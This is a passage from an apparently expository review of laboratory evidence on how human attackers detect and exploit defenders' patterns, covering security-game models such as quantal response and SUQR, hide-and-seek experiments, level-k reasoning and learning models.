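The students' choices were not random from round to round either. Across both games, 26 of the 60 students failed a test of independence, and 22 of those switched less often than chance would produce. A statistical model of the data suggests that players tended to keep a strategy for some time before changing it. A Column player who was choosing only Right had a 92% chance of still doing so in the next round.

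These habits can look like exploitation. In the earlier Arizona study, when Right was the better choice against a program, a player counted as "better responding" if they chose Left fewer than 41 times in the last 100 rounds. Seven of the 15 Column players in *Man versus Nash* met that standard against a program with no weakness. None of the 15 Row players did, and only one player in either role met the corresponding standard for Left.

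The Row results from Arizona therefore hold up well. So does the finding that Column players exploited programs that rarely played Left, because few people choose Left that often without a reason. The Column results for Right are less clear, because some players may have been choosing Right anyway. Still, habit alone is unlikely to explain why every Column player passed when the program played Left very often.

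### Why an attacker misses an opportunity

A missed opportunity doesn't by itself reveal a limit on what people can see. The attacker may have thought the gain too small to be worth the effort, had too few rounds to detect the weakness, or been unable to keep track of the pattern. These explanations make different predictions:

- If the gain was too small, higher stakes should increase exploitation. More rounds would also help somewhat, because a discovery would pay off for longer.
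- If there were too few rounds, people should improve late in a longer game, even at the same stakes.
- If the pattern was beyond memory, neither change should help much, but a written record should.

Players had few rounds in which to detect a weakness, which explains part of the evidence. A student who counted the even-split computer's choices would need about 36 of the 50 rounds to put two standard errors between its true proportions and the equilibrium. The even split was also about 15 points from equilibrium, the distance beyond which the Arizona students began to earn more. In Holt and Palfrey's experiment, each block lasted 20 rounds, but detecting the average defender's error would take about 46 rounds when method 1 paid 2 or 8, and 100 or more when it paid 6 or 12.

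The students' poor results against the repeating cycle cannot be explained by too few rounds, because a student could see the whole cycle twice in the first six. Low stakes are also an unlikely explanation. Each point was worth $1.50, and a student who solved the cycle immediately could expect to earn up to about $15 more, when average earnings were $33. The remaining explanation is that an order is hard to notice or use, even when it is only three steps long. However, the students did not expect a cycle and may have spent the early rounds looking for something else.

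The rock-paper-scissors students still lost to the complex bots over 300 rounds, which also suggests a limit on the patterns people can handle. They received course credit rather than money, so higher stakes might have changed the result. Their questionnaire answers showed no significant difference in effort between bots, so frustration with the harder bots probably does not explain their losses.

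None of these experiments varied rounds and stakes separately while keeping the weakness the same, so they cannot measure how much each explanation contributes. They also tested people who had no notes. An intruder who logs patrol times, or has a computer search the log for patterns, does not have to remember the last two moves and may be able to exploit weaknesses that students in a laboratory did not.

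### One defender and many attackers

Even if most people miss a subtle weakness, a defender may face many attackers and suffer from the few who find it. The average share of 18% against the repeating cycle could mean that every student noticed a little, or that about one in five solved the cycle at once and the others gained nothing. In the second case, a defender facing ten such attackers would have an 89% chance of meeting at least one who solved it.

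Individual results varied considerably. Three defenders almost always guarded against method 1 when it paid 2 or 8, and the attacker facing one of them earned the maximum of $14.00 over 20 rounds. Another attacker had nearly the same opportunity but earned at most $10.60, slightly less than the equilibrium payoff of $10.67.

How much the few successful attackers matter depends on the damage they can do. If each attack does about the same damage, as with fare dodging, the defender's total loss depends on the average attacker. If a single breach is disastrous, or if the first person to find a weakness tells others, the average is a poor measure of the danger.

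Some of the few players who exploit a weakness will do so by accident. One Column player in *Man versus Nash* chose Left in only 1% of the last 100 rounds against an equilibrium opponent. By playing the same way against a program that played Left 91% of the time, this player would have captured nearly all of the available gain.

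## The case that human attackers follow preferences of their own

A defender can plan around attackers' preferences if many attackers share them and hold them as consistently as the player in *Man versus Nash* who almost never chose Left. Researchers on Stackelberg security games have pursued this idea since about 2010, mostly in online experiments where paid volunteers attack guarded targets. The researchers fit a model to the volunteers' choices, compute the defence that does best against the model, and test that defence on new volunteers.

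### What the attackers knew

In most of these experiments, attackers did not have to predict the defender's behavior. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) used a game with three guards and eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Before choosing a gate to open, the player sees the chance that a guard is behind each one, the points they win if there is no guard, and the points they lose if there is. A player may choose poorly because they misjudge the displayed chance, combine it badly with the possible win and loss, or want something other than the highest average score, but not because they failed to predict the defender.

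*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues) and *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues) used the same gates and also displayed what the defender stood to gain or lose at each. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues) replaced the gates with a map of a wildlife park, but still displayed the chance of meeting a ranger in each square.

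The exception is a game about opportunistic theft on a metro, which 167 people played for *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, by Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues. Players saw the average share of time officers spent at each station, but not how the officers moved between stations. A player who had just met an officer therefore had to guess where that officer would go next.

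### Quantal response: choice with noise

Let *x* be the chance that a guard covers a target, *R* the attacker's reward if the target is open, and *P* the penalty (a negative number) if it is guarded. The expected payoff of attacking target *i* is then:

Uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) × Rᵢ + xᵢ × Pᵢ

Under quantal response, the attacker chooses each target with a probability that rises with its expected payoff:

chance of attacking target i = e^(λUᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(λUₖ) over all targets k)

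The parameter λ measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows their choices approach the best response. Yang and colleagues estimated it at 0.76 from an earlier experiment and at 0.55 from their own volunteers. At 0.76, an attacker with two targets picks the better one 68% of the time if it is worth 1 point more, and 91% if it is worth 3 points more.

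Quantal response does not account for attackers' own preferences. In this model, two targets with the same expected payoff are equally attractive, even if one offers a safe small prize and the other a risky large one.

### SUQR: separate weights for guards, prizes and penalties

Nguyen and colleagues kept the formula but replaced expected payoff with a score that adds up what the player sees:

Sᵢ = w₁ × xᵢ + w₂ × Rᵢ + w₃ × Pᵢ

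They call the resulting model subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). They estimated its weights from 33 people who played 10 games. With λ set to 1, the weights were −9.85 for cover, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. An attacker who follows this model does not multiply the reward by the chance of winning it.

Suppose one guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 10 from hitting the rich target if it is unguarded and loses 2 if it is guarded. For the poor target, the attacker gains 4 if it is unguarded and loses 4 if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. In equilibrium, the defender guards the rich target 70% of the time, so the attacker gains 1.6 on average from attacking either target.

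If the defender covers the rich target only 65% of the time, attacking it earns 2.2 on average and attacking the poor target earns 1.2. The SUQR scores point the other way:

- Rich target: −9.85 × 0.65 + 0.37 × 10 + 0.15 × (−2) = −3.00
- Poor target: −9.85 × 0.35 + 0.37 × 4 + 0.15 × (−4) = −2.57

The model's attacker chooses the rich target with probability e^(−3.00) ÷ (e^(−3.00) + e^(−2.57)), or 39%. The table compares the model's probabilities for other defences with those from quantal response at λ = 0.76.

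| Cover on the rich target | Rich target earns | Poor target earns | SUQR attacker picks the better one | SUQR exploitation share | Quantal response attacker picks the better one | Quantal response exploitation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 63% | 39% | 82% | 70% |
| 65% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 39% | −1% | 68% | 47% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 92% | 79% | 68% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 97% | 92% | 82% | 55% |

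Because the SUQR attacker dislikes guards, they get nearly all of the available gain when the defender underprotects the low-value target, but almost none when the defender slightly underprotects the high-value one. An experimenter who tested only one of these defences would misjudge the attacker's skill.

In this example, a defender who knows the attacker's weights can cut the average loss only from 1.60 to 1.54, by setting cover on the rich target to about 67%. The weights come from games with eight gates, so the table illustrates the model but does not predict results for games with two targets.

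Nguyen and colleagues checked the model against choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. In a statistical test, quantal response was compatible with people's choices in 8% of the sets and SUQR in 51%. Adding two weights for the defender's own gains and losses lowered SUQR's share to 44%. SUQR therefore describes these attackers much better than noise around the best response does, though it still fails in about half the sets.

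### Defences built for imperfect attackers

DOBSS, the program behind the airport system ARMOR, computes the best defence against a perfect attacker. It has a weakness even if attackers never make mistakes, because several targets are usually tied for the attacker at equilibrium, and DOBSS assumes that the attacker picks the one that best suits the defender. Pita and colleagues point out that real attackers may not break ties this way.

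Yang and colleagues publish the payoffs and defences for each of their games, so the size of this problem is easy to calculate. In the first game, DOBSS makes all eight gates worth about 1.65 to the attacker. The table compares DOBSS with BRQR, which computes the best defence against a quantal response attacker, here with λ = 0.76.

| Gate | Attacker wins / loses | DOBSS cover | Defender's average under DOBSS | BRQR cover | Attacker's average under BRQR | Defender's average under BRQR |
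|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 7 | 49% | −3.1 | 57% | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 8 / 4 | 53% | −1.5 | 58% | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 3 / 6 | 15% | −1.5 | 18% | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 7 / 8 | 36% | 1.9 | 21% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6 / 4 | 44% | −2.1 | 51% | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 7 / 2 | 59% | 2.7 | 47% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 8 / 9 | 37% | 1.0 | 30% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 / 3 | 7% | −4.0 | 18% | 1.1 | −2.5 |

DOBSS assumes an attack at gate 6, which would earn the defender 2.7. If attackers choose evenly among the eight tied gates, the defender averages −0.8. In a game that isn't zero-sum, a defender can benefit from offering attackers a weakness that does little harm. BRQR does this by moving guards away from gate 4, where the defender loses only 1 point if an attack succeeds, and adding cover at gate 8. An attacker who always chose gate 4 would earn 3.9 instead of 1.65, but the defender would still gain 0.7.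 With λ between 0.55 and 0.76, quantal response predicts that attackers take between 41% and 54% of that extra payoff, and that the defender averages between 0.0 and 0.2.

COBRA, an earlier method, assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within a set margin of the best, and prepares for the one that would hurt the defender most. It also allows for bias in how people judge probabilities.

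Yang and colleagues tested ten defences under seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 people in each game. BRQR earned the defender significantly more than DOBSS under six of the seven sets and more than COBRA under five. Under the remaining sets, neither DOBSS nor COBRA was clearly better than BRQR.

One game shows why COBRA's cutoff failed. At one gate, an attacker gained 1 point if it was unguarded and lost 10 if it was guarded. COBRA put this gate outside the margin and left it unguarded, so attacking it was certain to gain 1 point. About 10% of players attacked it, although another gate was worth 3.2 points on average, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

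MATCH, the method of Pita and colleagues, uses no model of the attacker. It limits how much worse off the defender can be if the attacker chooses a target other than the best one. If that target would earn the attacker 1 point less than the best one, choosing it can leave the defender at most β points worse off. Pita and colleagues set β to 1 and compared MATCH with BRQR in 104 sets of payoffs, with 363 people who played 8,823 games. In the 100 sets that they chose for this test, MATCH earned the defender significantly more in 42 and BRQR in 6.

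BRQR may have lost because its λ was wrong, so they re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets that MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is nearly random choice, to 1.39. In a new test with 41 people, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 sets and BRQR won none. Using only sets that MATCH had already won favours MATCH, but the spread of the estimates still counts against BRQR, because it means that no single level of noise describes how people choose.

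Nguyen and colleagues then built SU-BRQR, which computes the best defence against a SUQR attacker. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games.

| Comparison | Attackers | Sets of payoffs | First significantly better | No clear difference | Second significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRQR and DOBSS | Online workers | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| BRQR and COBRA | Online workers | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
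| MATCH and BRQR | Online workers | 100 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SU-BRQR and MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SU-BRQR and improved MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR and DOBSS | Intelligence experts | 22 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| SU-BRQR and MATCH | Intelligence experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR and MATCH, 24 gates | Online workers | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with new weights | Online workers | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

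SU-BRQR's advantage over MATCH was often small. In their first contest, it led by less than 0.4 points per game on 8 of the 22 sets of payoffs, when a single attack could take up to 10 points from the defender. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen the 22 sets so that the competing defences would differ, which makes a clear winner more likely than in a typical game.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an improved version of MATCH, which used the SUQR scores and a tuned β, and it closed most of the gap. A better description of what attackers like helped both methods, which weakens the paper's conclusion that modelling attackers works better than guarding against every deviation.

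### Whether these attackers exploit weak cover at all

In the games that Yang and colleagues used for testing, attackers chose the target with the highest expected payoff 33% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice among eight gates. The 33% figure can understate exploitation because it includes games against DOBSS, where the best gate led the others by only a few hundredths of a point and attackers lost almost nothing by missing it. A fairer measure is how often they chose from COBRA's set of near-best targets, which typically allows a shortfall of 2 to 3 points. They did so about 65% of the time.

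Players also responded to changes in cover. In two games, BRQR gave the least cover to a gate worth only 1 point to the attacker, and more than 10% of players attacked it. When a revised defence covered that gate more heavily, none of the 80 players attacked it. Those who had attacked the gate noticed its weak cover and acted on it, even though the reward hardly justified the attempt.

A comparison of nine attacker models, using data from more than 1,000 people and 25,000 games, found that participants tended to choose the targets with the highest payoff but avoided heavily guarded ones, even when those had a high reward or expected payoff. In two of the three experiments, the defender's payoffs also influenced their choices.

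The SUQR weights give a rough idea of how far this avoidance goes. Suppose a gate has a reward of 5 points, a penalty of 5 if the attacker is caught, and average cover of three guards for eight gates. An attacker who maximises expected payoff would need 0.16 points of extra reward to accept one more percentage point of cover there. The weights imply that the online workers wanted 0.27 points, or 0.29 when they faced 24 gates. The gap does not hold everywhere, because maximising expected payoff gives cover more weight at a rich gate under heavy guard.

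All these weights describe a population. Nguyen and colleagues had too little data on each person to fit individual weights. If some players always chose the best gate and others always chose the safest, the average would resemble a single attacker who weighs both. A defender who faces many attackers can work with the average, but the average does not establish that any particular attacker has these preferences.

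### Several rounds over several weeks

Players in the gate games met each defence only once. In the experiment by Kar and colleagues, volunteers played poachers in five rounds spread over an average of 2.3 weeks. Nine rangers protected a park of 25 squares, and each player chose one square for a snare. Between rounds, the researchers refitted their models and changed the patrols. About 38 people per group finished all five rounds.

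SUQR broke down on the first round's data. On two of the maps, its estimated weight for cover came out positive, as if poachers liked rangers, although players were in fact choosing squares with low to moderate cover. Kar and colleagues repaired the model by letting the perceived chance of meeting a ranger differ from the displayed chance *p*:

perceived chance = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

On one map, they estimated δ as 1.2 and γ as 1.6. With those values, players treated a 10% chance as about 3%, a 30% chance as 24% and a 70% chance as 82%. They acted as if capture was less likely than it was on lightly guarded squares and more likely than it was on heavily guarded ones. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risks, predicts the reverse, that people exaggerate small chances and play down large ones. Defences that Yang and colleagues built on prospect theory had generally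 done worse than BRQR in the gate games.

The metro experiment also produced a curve of this shape, but with δ at 3.4. On that curve, a 30% chance of meeting an officer feels like 47%, compared with 24% for the park players. In both studies, people underrated very light coverage and overrated heavy coverage, but the results conflict for all levels in between, so a defender could not safely apply either curve to a new setting.

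Players also appeared to react to their own luck. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar square in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Kar and colleagues take this as evidence that poachers adapt. But the screen already displayed the chance of capture, so players learned nothing new about it from one lucky escape. Part of the difference may also come from stable tastes, since people who like thinly guarded squares succeed more often and would return to such squares whatever happened.

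Their own model, SHARP, raises the appeal of squares where earlier attacks succeeded and lowers it where they failed. It extends these adjustments to similar squares that nobody has tried, and gives them less weight in early rounds. This caution mattered on one map in round two, where the defender's average payoff was −5.26 using SUQR with perceived chances, −0.18 using maximin, which prepares for the attack that would hurt most, and −0.10 using SHARP. Players had met only a few levels of cover in round one, so the SUQR model's predictions of how they would respond to the rest had to be extrapolated. Preferences measured under one defence predicted behaviour under another poorly until the players had seen more of the range. SHARP did better than the rival models in every later round on all the maps where they were compared.

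The players also did not choose squares by the stated reward alone. Each square's reward already included a deduction for distance from the poacher's starting point, so someone who only wanted points would have had no reason to consider distance again. Yet a model with separate inputs for animals and distance predicted choices better than one that used the reward, and on one map it roughly halved the squared error.

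### Thieves who can move on

In the metro game, players collected stars from six stations while two officers patrolled. A player who met an officer lost time and the stars at that station but faced no further penalty. Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues compared a model of a perfectly rational attacker with nine other models. The rational model predicted players' movements worst, with a typical error of 0.196 in the probability of each move. The error was 0.187 for quantal response, 0.175 for SUQR, and 0.164 for SUQR with perceived chances and perceived gains. The ranking matches that in the gate games, but even the best model had an error only about a sixth lower than the rational model's.

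The weights changed when a player had just met an officer. Distance counted for much less (−0.43 instead of −0.76), so players were more willing to travel across the network. Average cover also counted for slightly less. This may be sensible, since an officer at the player's station is a better clue to the next few minutes than a long-run average.

The fitted model also implies that players enjoyed moving to a richer station more than they disliked moving to a poorer one. Most research on risk finds the opposite, that losses weigh more than gains. The players may have differed because the game had no penalties. Missing some stars at one station is a mild loss, and a burglar who risks prison could weigh losses quite differently.

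### Risk-taking and biases in recent studies

Players in the gate games had to attack something, but participants in *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions* (Kapadia, Unson and colleagues, 2025) could decline. The study gave 454 US adults 24 scenarios with different rewards and chances of success, and some scenarios signalled that the target's outer layer was defended. People attacked more often when the target was undefended and the expected payoff was high, as the paper's game model predicts. They were less likely to attack for a large reward with a low chance of success than for a smaller reward with a higher chance. Players in the gate games showed the same wariness of guards, though it is a mistake only when the larger, less likely reward has the higher expected payoff.

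People who described themselves as risk-takers attacked more often than others. If risk-takers are also more likely to become attackers in real life, an average over ordinary adults will overstate how well guards deter real attackers.

In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions*, Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed 525,771 answers that 26,716 people submitted to picoCTF, an educational site where users solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden text called a flag. Participants kept trying the same puzzle after repeated failures, even though each further attempt was less likely to succeed. The researchers interpret this as the sunk cost fallacy, persisting because of effort already spent. They also found that people submitted the right flag in the wrong format, which they attribute to availability bias, a reliance on whatever comes most easily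 to mind.

Both findings have other explanations, some of which Carreira and colleagues raise. A participant may try again because the last attempt revealed something, and may omit the wrapper around a flag through inattention. The logs don't record when people started each puzzle, so nobody can tell when moving on would have been wiser. Many users were students, and no defender was trying to stop them. The study supports the idea that attackers can waste effort on a strong target, but it offers little evidence about how they choose between targets.

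Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, tested more experienced people. They paid 33 professional hackers, penetration testers and others with similar skills $150 an hour to break into a simulated company network and steal data. One of two servers was up to date except for some very old software with a known flaw. This combination is so rare that an attacker should suspect a trap. An attacker showing base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how rare something is and judge by its striking details, would go after the flaw anyway.

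The researchers found base rate neglect among the participants, who performed significantly worse in the condition designed to exploit it. However, both conditions included the suspicious server, and the experimental condition added about 20 files that resembled the data the attackers wanted. The comparison therefore measures how well convincing decoys hold attackers' attention once they are on the wrong server, and the bias may have contributed little. Looking at both servers could also be reasonable when attackers can exploit the old flaw quickly and reliably.

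Even so, the result is useful because the skilled attackers had to decide whether an apparent weakness was real, and their readiness to believe in it worked against them. The gate games could not test this, because their players saw the true chance of meeting a guard, so every weakness they saw was real.

### Whether volunteers resemble real attackers

No real offender risked losing their freedom in the gate, park or metro games. Yang and colleagues paid 1 cent per point. Pita and colleagues paid 15 cents, but only for a small sample of each person's games. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lab does not reproduce real conditions or the real population of attackers, but they expect the results to carry over because the models are based on features of decision-making that many other studies support.

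The direction of any error is hard to guess. Someone who risks prison should avoid guards more than a volunteer who risks a few cents, while someone committed to a cause may avoid them less. Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues suggest that perfect rationality is a fair assumption for terrorists, who have the time and motive to plan a single attack carefully, but a poor one for street criminals.

Pita et al. and Nguyen et al. also screened their players, discarding those who failed to choose an obviously best gate in two simple test games. The departures from best response therefore came from people who could recognise an easy opportunity, and a random sample of the public would probably have departed further.

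Nguyen and colleagues offer the most direct check, comparing online workers with 27 intelligence experts who were current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. With plain quantal response, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. At those values, when two targets differ by 1 point, an expert picks the better one 71% of the time and a worker 68% of the time. Experts earned a higher expected payoff than workers in 34 of 44 games, but the difference was significant in only 9 of them.

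The experts' preferences were also closer to a perfect attacker's. At the gate with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 5, their SUQR weights imply that they wanted 0.20 points of extra reward for each extra percentage point of cover, compared with 0.16 for a perfect attacker and 0.27 for the workers. If training explains the difference, a defence tuned to online workers will lose some of its advantage against professionals. SU-BRQR's results fit that pattern. It had a clear lead over MATCH against workers, but against experts the lead shrank to 6 wins, 3 losses and 13 draws. But 27 intelligence officers are a small sample, and they are not attackers either.

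There is less evidence from the field. Kar and colleagues cite surveys of snares in South Africa's Kruger National Park that found much of the poaching happens within 5 kilometres of the border. Real poachers evidently care about distance, as the volunteers did, but a long walk takes time and effort, so this does not prove that they depart from the best response.

Wildlife and fishery patrols have adopted models related to SUQR, but this shows whether the models are useful only if someone compares the results with those of another defence. On two maps in the park experiment, a version of the model first used for the wildlife patrols did worst of all those tested. Yang and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could start with the settings from their experiments, or with more cautious ones close to the standard equilibrium, and adjust them over time.

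## How human attackers predict a defender

The gate games showed players the chance of meeting a guard, but most attackers have to work it out for themselves. Some may predict what the defender will do and choose the best response. Others may ignore the defender and repeat whatever has worked before. Attackers can find a weakness that never changes either way, because someone who notices that target A usually gives a reward of 3 does not need to know where the guard is. The two strategies lead to different choices on a first attempt, when nothing has worked yet, and after the defence changes.

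### Reasoning about an unfamiliar opponent

Level-k models describe how people might reason about an opponent they have never met. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the two-target game, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, suppose level-0 players on both sides choose at random. A level-1 attacker expects the guard to be at A half the time and strikes A. A level-1 defender expects both targets to be attacked equally often and covers A, where the loss would be larger. A level-2 attacker expects the guard to be at A and strikes B.

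The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, assumes that each player expects opponents to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The expected share of level *h* is proportional to τ^h ÷ h!, where τ is the average number of reasoning steps that people take. A level-2 attacker therefore thinks that level-1 defenders are τ times as common as level-0 defenders. If τ is 1.5, this attacker expects 40% of defenders to choose at random and 60% to cover A. The attacker then expects to find the guard at A 80% of the time, so B is the better target. If τ is 0.5, the attacker expects the guard at A only 67% of the time and strikes A. Two attackers who reason equally far can therefore choose different targets because they disagree about how many defenders choose at random.

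### Hide-and-seek

The best-known evidence on first encounters comes from hide-and-seek experiments that Ariel Rubinstein ran in the 1990s, most of them with Amos Tversky and Dana Heller. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) reanalysed the results in *Fatal Attraction*. In the main game, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other opened one box. In equilibrium, both players choose all four boxes equally often, so the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. In two other versions, the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid.

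| Labels | Object | Hiders' choices, boxes 1 to 4 (%) | Seekers' choices, boxes 1 to 4 (%) | Seekers open the right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A A | Prize | 9, 36, 40, 15 | 13, 31, 45, 11 | 32% |
| A A B A | Prize | 22, 35, 19, 25 | 13, 51, 21, 15 | 28% |
| 1 2 3 4 | Prize | 25, 22, 36, 18 | 20, 18, 48, 14 | 29% |
| A B A A (unpaid) | Prize | 16, 18, 44, 22 | 16, 19, 54, 11 | 32% |
| A A B A | Mine | 24, 39, 18, 18 | 29, 36, 14, 22 | 27% |
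| 1 2 3 4 | Mine | 18, 20, 44, 17 | 19, 25, 36, 19 | 27% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen hider and seeker pick the same box. Seekers beat the equilibrium rate in every version with a prize. In the main game, which had 53 hiders and 62 seekers, a seeker who always opened the third box would have found the prize 40% of the time. The seekers' exploitation share was therefore about 47%.

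An intruder is more like a hider, though, because both want to be where the other player is not. Hiders in the main game escaped 68% of the time, compared with 75% in equilibrium and 89% for anyone who used the fourth box, so their exploitation share was about minus 50%. In the mine games, which resemble an attack on a network with one decoy, the attackers are the seekers. They hit the mine slightly more often than in equilibrium, but their choices did not differ significantly from an even spread over the four boxes.

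Hiders and seekers both favoured the least conspicuous box, which was the A in the middle of the row, or box 3 when the boxes had numbers. Rubinstein and Tversky concluded that this showed "little or no strategic thinking". But if everyone were only avoiding boxes that stand out, hiders and seekers should choose this box equally often, and across the four prize games about 50% of seekers and 37% of hiders chose it. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors if every choice was independent, although in the main game alone it is only 5 points and could easily be chance. In the mine games, where the hider wants a match, hiders chose the box more often than seekers did.

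Quantal response does not explain this difference, because its equilibrium version also predicts an even spread for both roles. Level-k reasoning can, and Crawford (2018) sets out the steps for the prize games in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. Level-0 players favour the boxes that stand out, which are B and the two ends. A level-1 hider therefore chooses the middle A, and a level-1 seeker looks elsewhere. A level-2 seeker expects level-1 hiders to use the middle A and opens it. A level-2 hider may still choose the middle A, expecting seekers to look elsewhere, and only a level-3 hider avoids it. If enough people reason two or three steps ahead, seekers choose the middle A more often than hiders do.

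This explanation depends on which boxes stand out. Crawford and Iriberri decided that the end boxes do, partly because the model then fitted better. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which boxes people find salient, and the model did not explain behaviour with any of these measures. Heap, Rojo-Arjona and Sugden (2014) found that a single description of level-0 play could not account for both hide-and-seek and games in which two players try to choose the same label. Crawford replies that even naive players can tell these games apart, so they need not start from the same level-0 play in both. The difference between the roles is still good evidence that some people consider what the opponent wants, but it is much less certain how many steps of reasoning they use.

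### Learning from rewards and learning from the defender's moves

With repetition, an attacker can learn. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the attacker keeps a value *U* for each action and changes it after a reward *R*:

new U = U + a × (R − U)

The learning rate *a* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the attacker values target A at 1.0 and target B at 0.9. The attacker strikes A, finds it open and earns 3, which raises A's value to 1.0 + 0.3 × (3 − 1.0) = 1.6. The next day the guard is at A and the attacker earns nothing, so A's value falls to 1.6 + 0.3 × (0 − 1.6) = 1.12. A second failure at A lowers its value to 0.78, which is below B's 0.9, so the attacker moves to B.

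A belief learner counts the defender's moves instead. Suppose this attacker has seen the guard at A on 10 of 20 days. The same win and two losses bring the count to 12 of 23, or 52%. An attack on A is then worth 1.43 and an attack on B 0.52, so the belief learner stays with A. The two attackers also differ in what they learn about the target they did not attack. The reinforcement learner's value for B stays at 0.9, whereas the belief learner knows that B was open on both days when the guard was at A.

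Shachat and Swarthout built a belief model to explain why some of their Arizona students exploited the program much better than others. In the model, a student keeps a count for Left and a count for Right, both starting at 1. After each round, the student multiplies both counts by a discount factor, then adds 1 to the count for the program's latest move. Before choosing, the student draws a random belief about the program's share of Left, between 0 and 1, from a beta distribution determined by the two counts. The average belief is the Left count divided by the total, and the beliefs vary less as the counts grow. The student best responds to the drawn belief, so a Row player chooses Left if it is above two thirds.

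The table shows a Row player with a discount of 0.5 whose opponent plays Right, Right and then Left. The last column is for a player who sees the same moves but forgets nothing.

| Round | Program's previous move | Left count | Right count | Chance of choosing Left | Chance with no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | Right | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | Right | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3% | 4% |
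| 4 | Left | 1.125 | 0.875 | 42% | 11% |

The working paper's formula for the last step has 1.75 in place of the correct Right count, 0.875. The correct count gives 41.7%, close to the paper's figure of 0.41, while 1.75 would give about 17%.

A single move by the program raises the forgetful player's chance of choosing Left from 3% to 42%. Such a player can never become sure of what the program will do, because the two counts together cannot stay above 1 ÷ (1 − discount), which is 2 here. Shachat and Swarthout estimated a discount for each student, and the estimates ranged from 0.46 to 1.01 (the highest value they allowed), with a median of about 0.85 in both roles. At that median, a belief rests on the equivalent of only six or seven rounds, although the screen displayed the whole history. This would explain why many students exploited a large weakness without settling on the best response.

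For 63 of the 102 students, the model predicted choices better than the student's overall share of Left did. That is a demanding comparison, because the overall share is known only after the game ends. But the result does not prove that the students were forming beliefs. In matching pennies, a player who best responds to the opponent's last move repeats a choice that just won and switches after a loss. A player who ignores the opponent and simply repeats what worked makes the same choices. The shorter a player's memory, the harder it is to distinguish these two kinds of player, and Shachat and Swarthout did not fit a reinforcement model for comparison.

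### Fitting both kinds of learning to the same people

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, did compare the two. They had 64 people in Lyon play a two-action game against each other, in two blocks of 100 rounds with different opponents. After each round, both players saw the payoff table and both choices. The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices:

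- Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that uses only the player's own past rewards.
- Fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past moves and best responds to them.
- The influence model, which also allows for the effect of the player's own past choices on what the opponent will do next.

The influence model fit most people best. Simpler models were the best fit for nearly a third of people, and reinforcement alone for fewer than 10%. So with full information about the opponent's moves, most people acted more as if they were predicting the opponent than repeating moves that had worked, and many seemed to expect the opponent to learn from them.

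The game was harder for Player 2. Both players would earn the same in equilibrium, but Player 1's biggest prize came from the action they would choose two thirds of the time in equilibrium, while Player 2's came from the action they would choose only a third of the time. People playing as Player 2 chose that action in 48% of rounds in the first block and 45% in the second, and only 15% of them outscored their opponent. Those whose choices looked more like the influence model's were less drawn to the big prize and lost by smaller margins.

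An attacker often resembles Player 2, since the attacker's equilibrium mix in the two-target game also favours the poorer target. An attacker who prefers rich targets is therefore easier to predict and slower to notice what the defender is doing. But the experiment had no targets or guards, and 1,000 points were worth only €1.

### Attackers who see only their own results

Intruders who attack an unguarded target rarely see where the guard was, and the attackers in the decoy experiment never did. Gutierrez and colleagues compared five models with those attackers' behaviour.

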